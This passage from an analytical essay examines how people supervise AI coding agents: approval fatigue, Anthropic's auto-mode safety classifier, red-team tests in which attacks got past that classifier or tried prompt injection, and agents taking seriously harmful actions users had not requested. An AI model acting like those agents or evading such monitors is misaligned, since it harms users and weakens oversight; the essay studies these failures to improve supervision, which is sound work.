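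In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who remembers what they meant would be better placed to catch such a mistake if they read the approval prompt.

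When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. It returns to the supervisor only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so the supervisor usually doesn't have to do anything when the classifier wrongly blocks an action.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, an agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The results also cover only flagged sessions and rely on an AI model's grading of harm.

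Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, also tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode could add little protection in that test.

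Auto mode saves attention whether or not the agent has become more predictable, because a classifier takes over reviewing actions, which people were doing badly. But the classifier looks for dangerous actions, so it will pass a harmless command that produces a wrong answer. The billing code that ignored refunds, for instance, doesn't delete or leak anything, so a person still has to judge the finished work.

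Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, also considers auto mode not entirely safe, but notes that many people had been approving requests mostly without thinking.

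### Why people stop approving each step

A supervisor might stop approving each step because the agent has improved, because they have learned to predict it, because they are tired of being asked, or because they have just discovered the auto-approve setting. All of these would increase auto-approval, but only some would save attention without letting more failures through.

Default settings explain part of the change. New users of Claude Code had to approve actions unless they chose otherwise, so some of the rise with experience came from people discovering that they had a choice. Anthropic reversed the default on August 14, 2026, when it began starting new sessions in auto mode for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If fewer people now approve each action, that no longer shows that they decided to trust the agent.

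Better agents probably explain another part. By their 750th session, users were working with newer models than they had started with, so experience and model quality increased together. But Anthropic notes that the longest uninterrupted turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that people were also changing how they used the models they had.

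The users and their tasks also changed. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before 750 sessions, leaving users who trusted it more from the start. Anthropic estimates, from a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% over seven months. More ambitious tasks can require more corrections, so the higher interruption rate might reflect harder work rather than closer monitoring.

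Fatigue could explain the decline within a session, but it explains the rise in interruptions poorly. Tired people might approve everything, but they would have less energy to notice problems and step in. Still, the two trends could come from different people, since the averages would combine experienced users who monitor actively with those who have stopped looking.

If people approve an agent's actions because it is predictable, they should approve freely where it is reliable and look closely where it often fails. The published figures don't break down approvals by the agent's reliability. Interviews offer some clues about how people see their own behavior. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once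 I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

This user relied on the agent's track record rather than on knowledge of which tasks it would fail. Others described less deliberate choices. One said they knew they should check more but lacked the discipline, and another said that when busy they might not notice they had stopped thinking. A third began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

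In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task done correctly came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success can be enough to make people less careful again.

In this experiment, participants who often gave multi-step tasks to AI supervised it no more thoroughly and fixed no more silent defects than those who rarely did. A user with hundreds of sessions may therefore know how to operate an agent without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

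None of these studies varied how consistent an agent was and measured how long people spent supervising it. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest. They timed participants and varied whether a defect in the agent was present and visible, but they did not vary how consistently the agent behaved. The link between predictability and less supervision in everyday use remains an inference.

### What supervising does to the supervisor

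Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", a stronger claim than that people get tired of prompts. As people delegate more work, they get less practice at gathering evidence, questioning conclusions and doing the underlying task. They then become worse at judging the agent, which makes it easier to accept its work without question.

Unlike ordinary fatigue, loss of skill would persist after a night's sleep. There is little direct evidence of it among people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts, research on other kinds of automation, and early evidence that people who write essays with AI show less connectivity between brain regions. The essay research doesn't show that these people become worse at reviewing essays. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but this was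 a self-assessment rather than a measurement.

The argument also includes a feedback loop, because developers often train models on human approval. If tired people approve work because it is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans over correct work. The next agent's work would then be even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers treat approval as proof of quality.

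The planted commands suggest that a user's approval may be weak evidence that a command is safe. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts. If testers approved harmless commands at the same 97% rate, approval would reduce the odds that a command is dangerous by only 11%. If one in 1,000 commands were dangerous, about 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands would be. Late in a session, when testers approved 95% of dangerous commands, the reduction would be about 2%. An AI company that trained on such approvals would learn almost nothing about safety from them.

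Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to break the loop. Software can ask people to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers can rotate reviewers, require breaks and have people regularly do tasks without AI. They can also stop rewarding staff for how much work they approve, and keep reviewing separate from jobs that benefit from approval.

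Employers can also look for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. A falling rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has become worse. The fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff is ambiguous in this way. The rise in success rates suggests that the agent improved, but planted errors would be a more independent test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers like this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure.

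Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a changing task. Agents may also improve too quickly for people to adjust. People can adapt when they get feedback, as the programmers did, but without it they may learn only that approving everything usually works.

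Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays can help, but argue that the benefit of a clearer explanation still depends on whether the reader is willing and able to think critically about it. The auto mode results suggest another option, which is to stop asking people to make decisions that a machine makes better. That would remove many of the prompts that tire people out, but it wouldn't restore their practice at the underlying work.

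### Less attention per task and more in total

People may spend more time supervising agents even if each task needs less attention, because they give agents more tasks. Anthropic is a useful case because its staff use agents heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agents had first worked more hours than employees only in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

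Managing agents became a larger part of the job. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing, rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). Some of this work may reduce supervision later, as when an employee sets up one agent to sort requests from the others.

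Attention per hour of agent work probably fell at the same time. If time spent on meta-work grew in proportion to its share of sessions, it slightly more than doubled. If agents' hours per employee also grew sixfold over the same period, employees gave each hour of agent work about 63% less attention. This estimate is only illustrative, because a share of sessions isn't a share of time and the two increases may not cover the same months.

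An earlier Anthropic survey of its staff found a similar pattern. Employees reported spending slightly less time on each category of task but producing considerably more, and estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. These are self-reports, and the reported time includes all work on the tasks, not just supervision.

There is far too much output for anyone to read in full. Hochstein gives estimates of how long it would take a person to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute:

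| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would finish about 9% of the output. Much of it presumably doesn't need reading, but someone has to decide which parts do.

Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input. At that rate, a person needs five open sessions to get as much work as one agent would do running continuously. But an agent that waits three hours for a one-minute answer uses only one minute of its supervisor's time. Hochstein also points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

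Opening more sessions to fill the gaps makes it harder to decide which agent to help first. One engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, argues that the agents have too little information about what the engineer is doing to judge when an interruption is justified. An agent that reliably indicated how urgent its request was would take up less of the engineer's attention, even if it failed just as often.

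The total matters because a supervisor's time is limited. Suppose a supervisor has ten hours a week for reviews, which is enough for 100 reviews of six minutes each, and every review finds any failure. For every 100 tasks, the agent fails 10 and flags 20 as doubtful, including eight of the failures, as in the earlier example. The table shows what happens when the organisation gives the agent more work:

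| Tasks per week | What the supervisor reviews | Attention per task | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every task | 6 minutes | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 500 | Every flagged task | 1.2 minutes | 40 of 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Half the flagged tasks | 0.6 minutes | 40 of 100 | 60 |

At 500 tasks, the flags let the same supervisor handle five times as much work and still catch 80% of the failures. Doubling the work to 1,000 tasks halves the attention per task, but the supervisor catches the same number of failures, so the share caught falls to 40%. The organisation may still decide the extra work is worth 50 more missed failures a week. But if it tracked only attention per task, the change would look like an improvement.

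## What predictability costs in capability

Under premise 4, the attention that a predictable agent saves has to be worth more than any ability it loses. If people catch and fix every extra failure, the exchange is worthwhile when

monitoring time saved per task > extra failures per task × time to fix each one

In the example of the two agents, the flags saved 3.6 minutes per task, or six hours per 100 tasks. Twelve extra failures would use up that time if each took 30 minutes to fix, and a single extra failure would more than use it up if fixing it took an eight-hour day. On long tasks, a small loss of capability can therefore cancel a large saving in attention.

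### Why better agents may be harder to predict

An agent that knows several ways to do a task can do it differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is why larger models often vary more between runs than smaller ones. A developer could restrict the agent to one fixed procedure, but the procedure would fail on cases the developer didn't foresee. For example, a refund agent that always asks for an order number can't help a customer who never received one.

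A supervisor may also be unable to predict an agent that is better at the job than they are. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. To build a computer that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves unaided.

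*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents a similar argument as a proof. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, which is a contradiction. The argument rules out only exact and consistent prediction. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof but accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. That is usually enough for a supervisor choosing which tasks to check.

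### Predicting results instead of steps

Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would play to win, but not which moves it would make. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer can predict either player's next move equally well, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one for reasons the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

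How a supervisor should react to an odd step therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose odd steps appear in 10% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds on 99% of tasks, a run with an odd step has a 3% chance of failing. If it succeeds on 60%, the chance is 67%. Many current agents are closer to the second case, so their supervisors can't yet assume that an odd step is a clever one.

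An agent's side effects can also be predictable when its steps are not. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program can only choose moves. An agent with a command line and an internet connection has no such limit unless someone restricts its permissions.

Predicting an agent's results is enough if the supervisor can recognise a good result and knows that the agent can't do serious damage while producing it. Converting a thousand files in an isolated copy of a project, with a complete set of tests, would meet both conditions. The fruit-fly analysis would fail the first, because an unsound method produced numbers that looked right. A task that involves sending payments would fail the second, since a correct final balance doesn't undo a payment to the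 wrong person.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by their results. Its benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and accepts any sequence of steps that leaves the right records in the database and changes nothing else. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so neither the closing message nor the individual tool calls reliably showed whether the task was complete. A supervisor who relies on results therefore has to inspect the database records.

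### Whether better models are less consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both of their benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the web-research questions. Larger models were generally better calibrated and performed better with reworded tasks and faulty tools, but they were not more consistent. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

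These results don't establish a trade-off between predictability and capability. Reliability rose slowly, but without a loss of accuracy. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failing the same tasks every time. For example, *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests agents on rebuilding circuits from experiments on their pins, reports that GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max got similar scores on repeated trials only because both scored close to zero.

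Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each task, which gives a better view of how consistency varies with accuracy. They don't report outcome consistency, but their figures are enough to calculate it. If *m* is a model's average success rate and *v* is the variance of its success rates across tasks, the formula from earlier becomes

outcome consistency = (2*m* − 1)² + 4*v*

The variance is the number of tasks multiplied by the square of the reported standard error. For Claude Opus 5, this is 507 × 0.0191², or 0.185, which gives a consistency of 0.85.

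| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.7% | 0.89 |

The most accurate model is also among the most consistent, so high capability doesn't rule out consistency. Mistral Large 3 scores highest on consistency because it fails almost every task. Between those extremes, accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeed almost equally often, but a supervisor could learn much more from Opus 5's past results on a task. Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 17.6% for Kimi K3, whose average success rate is only nine points lower.

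An organisation may still face a trade-off when choosing between particular models. GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent than the older GPT-5.4, but its success rate on these tasks is seven percentage points lower. If each extra failure takes 30 minutes to fix, the extra consistency has to save more than two minutes of monitoring per task to make up for the time spent on fixes.

### Incoherent failures

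Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the error from differences between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent component.

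Error-incoherence and inconsistency can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p* on every task, and the error is the squared distance from success. The total error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence equals *p*.

| Agent | Error | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
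| 90% chance on every task | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

When an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the agent becomes more consistent, but a larger share of its remaining error is incoherent. Its supervisor has fewer failures to handle but cannot learn which tasks will fail.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign of erratic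 behaviour but only a weak sign of failure, which makes it less useful as a warning than developers assume.

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

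Results for newer models differ on the business tasks. By the squared-error measure, variance accounts for only about 11% of Claude Opus 5's error and 8% of GPT-6 Astra's, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for Kimi K3. The two most consistent models each fail on mostly the same tasks from one attempt to the next. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, failures also recurred in one of three groups of tasks, where 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

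These findings can both be true. The business tasks are short, averaging four to nine actions, and error-incoherence rises with length. A flaw in a benchmark's checks would also look like a failure the agent repeats every time. But the newer results weaken the idea that capable agents inevitably fail erratically. Hägele and colleagues say they didn't investigate what causes erratic failure, and they warn that consistent errors could dominate when developers train a model towards a badly specified goal.

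### The legibility tax

The clearest measured trade-off is between accuracy and legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the models became accurate, but their solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

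The researchers then tried a different method, in which a large model wrote solutions and a much smaller one judged them. The large model sometimes had to write a correct solution that the small one would accept, and sometimes a wrong solution that would fool it. The researchers retrained the small model on these attempts and repeated the process. People judged the solutions the large model wrote for the correct-answer task as well as they had judged its solutions before any of this training, and the model had become more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax.

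Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. Saved review time would struggle to make up for a gap that large. It means 20 extra failures per 100 problems, and if each takes 30 minutes to fix, that adds an average of six minutes of work per problem. A supervisor whose reviews took six minutes would break even only if the clearer solutions cut that time to zero.

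Kim and Lee avoided the loss by using separate models for the two jobs. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right alone and 56.9% with the translator. Their version of the earlier method got only 22.3%, although they note that it didn't let the model reason before writing its proof, which may have widened the gap. Their results show that translation can preserve accuracy, but they used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

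A translation also might not describe how the solver reached its answer. A reader who can verify the new proof from start to finish doesn't need that information, but a supervisor does if they have to approve the method the agent used or want to know which files it opened.

### Updates that move the error boundary

An update that improves an agent can also make its failures harder for a supervisor to predict. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied updates that make a system more accurate but conflict with what its users have learned about it. They call an update compatible if it matches users' experience of the system.

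Suppose a supervisor reviews the 20 kinds of task where an agent's failures usually occur and skips the other 80. The old version failed 10 tasks in 100, eight of them among the 20. A new version fails only six, but four of those are among the 80. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%. But even with an equally careful supervisor, the number of failures that reach users has doubled from two to four, because more of them now occur on tasks the supervisor skips.

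In three high-stakes domains, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for errors the old version didn't make. A stronger penalty makes the update more compatible but leaves the developer less freedom to improve accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted this penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off by an average of about 13% in one test, with very large differences between users. A developer whose model has millions of users probably can't do this for each of them.

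Results from Li and colleagues show how far the boundary can move between versions of an agent's model:

| Average success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 68.6% | 80.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Car insurance | 8.3% | 65.8% | 62.7% | 46.6% |
| Travel booking | 21.1% | 50.0% | 68.1% | 55.9% |
| Bank IT support | 35.7% | 70.6% | 65.3% | 60.9% |
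| Consulting IT and HR | 27.8% | 66.2% | 54.6% | 56.8% |

A team using Claude Opus 4.6 would have learned not to give it insurance claims. Insurance is no longer the weakest area for Opus 5, and bookings need more checking. A team that moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra would find that bookings had gone from the second-best area to the second-worst. Frequent releases make this problem worse, because people may have little time to learn where one version is reliable before the next replaces it.

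Organisations that buy a model can't retrain it, but they can keep a set of completed tasks and run each new version on them. The tasks that only the old version gets right show where the boundary has moved. This works much better with a consistent agent. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will fail about 10% of the tasks it solved last time even if nobody updated it, so a tester would need repeated runs to recognise a real change.

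Developers could also try to make separately trained models behave alike. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method for control problems that makes independent training runs behave more similarly and reduces differences in their performance. However, control problems are much simpler than office work, and two runs of the same training differ less than two generations of a commercial model do.

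### Rules and judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, describes the same trade-off in choosing between rules and judgement to guide a model. Clear rules make behaviour more transparent and predictable in advance, make violations easier to identify, and make the model harder to manipulate. They also don't depend on the model's good sense. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgement adapts to new situations but makes the model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate.

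Anthropic generally favours judgement over rules because it considers Claude capable enough to be trusted the way people trust experienced professionals. It also believes that narrow rules can have broad side effects in training. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

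Anthropic still sees a place for rules where errors would do severe damage, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation, so it sets a few hard constraints. Dividing the work between rules and judgement in this way is sensible for a supervisor. A fixed rule against deleting a production database barely limits what an agent can do, and it protects against a failure that would happen too fast to review.

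An agent that follows fixed rules can take less time to supervise than one that uses judgement, even if it fails more often, when the supervisor can tell in advance which tasks it might fail. Suppose the rule-following agent fails four tasks in 100, all of them among five unusual tasks. The agent that uses judgement fails only two, but these could be anywhere. Each review takes six minutes and each repair takes 30. To catch and repair every failure, the supervisor of the first agent reviews five tasks and repairs four, which takes 150 minutes. The supervisor of the second reviews all 100 and repairs two, which takes 660 minutes. If the supervisor can't recognise the unusual tasks in advance, the first agent also needs 100 reviews, which raises its total to 720 minutes and makes the agent that uses judgement the better choice.

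The comparison with experienced professionals has limits because an employer can learn an employee's habits over years, while a new model may replace an agent after a few months. Publishing the reasons behind a model's behaviour may partly make up for this. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany considers Claude's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency, even though many parts offer broad principles instead of clear rules. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as intended, so a supervisor still needs evidence of how it actually behaves.

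### Cheaper ways to gain predictability

Limited permissions probably reduce capability the least when an agent doesn't need the access it loses. An agent that can edit only a copy of a database can still solve the problem by any method, and its supervisor knows that the original is safe. Fixed checkpoints also let the agent choose its method, but they take up some of the supervisor's attention that predictability is supposed to save.

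Structured tools may make an agent's steps more regular, but the inputs to those steps, which sometimes matter more, can still vary. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using tools that required specific types of input. The models chose the same tools in the same order fairly reliably, with an average similarity of 0.87, but their inputs were less similar, at 0.69. A supervisor might correctly predict that an agent will issue a refund and still not know the amount. Limits on the inputs, such as a maximum refund, would address this more directly than a fixed order of steps.

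A standard format for final reports should also reduce capability very little, because it changes only how the agent presents its work. The closest evidence is Kim and Lee's translator, whose solutions generally became shorter and more structured with almost no loss of accuracy.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several other methods on tasks that involve operating a computer. They first removed the randomness from the models' text generation, then also had the agent reuse one plan in every run. In a separate test with stronger models, they rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success.

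| Change | Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| No randomness | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| No randomness | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| No randomness, one fixed plan | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 31.3% | 22.2% → 21.9% |
| No randomness, one fixed plan | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 26.2% | 12.5% → 18.8% |
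| No randomness, one fixed plan | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 26.4% | 15.2% → 16.9% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

Forcing agents to behave more uniformly helped two models and hurt one, so it doesn't always reduce capability. Clearer instructions raised both average success and repeated success for every model. Much of the agents' apparent inconsistency may come from interpreting a vague request differently each time.

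Clear instructions take time to write. If a failure takes 30 minutes to fix, the gain from clearer instructions is worth about three minutes of extra writing per task with GPT-5 and less than one minute with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took their wording from the benchmark's scoring programs, but few supervisors know their requirements that exactly in advance. The effort is easiest to justify for instructions that people will reuse many times.

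Developers can also train for consistency directly, but a model may then learn to be consistently wrong. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes a method that rewards similar behaviour across whole runs. In most tests it substantially reduced the variation between runs, especially in smaller models, but it could also reinforce unsuccessful behaviour. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents to behave the same way with differently designed tools, but keeps a separate training signal for solving the task so that agents can't make up for wrong actions by being consistent.

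Training only for correct results may achieve much of the same benefit. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on the outcomes of tasks in their test environment. Its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and its outcome consistency, by the formula above, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, for several models and training methods, the trained models still solved more tasks than the originals when both had many attempts at each one, so the training had not just narrowed them to the few methods that work most often.
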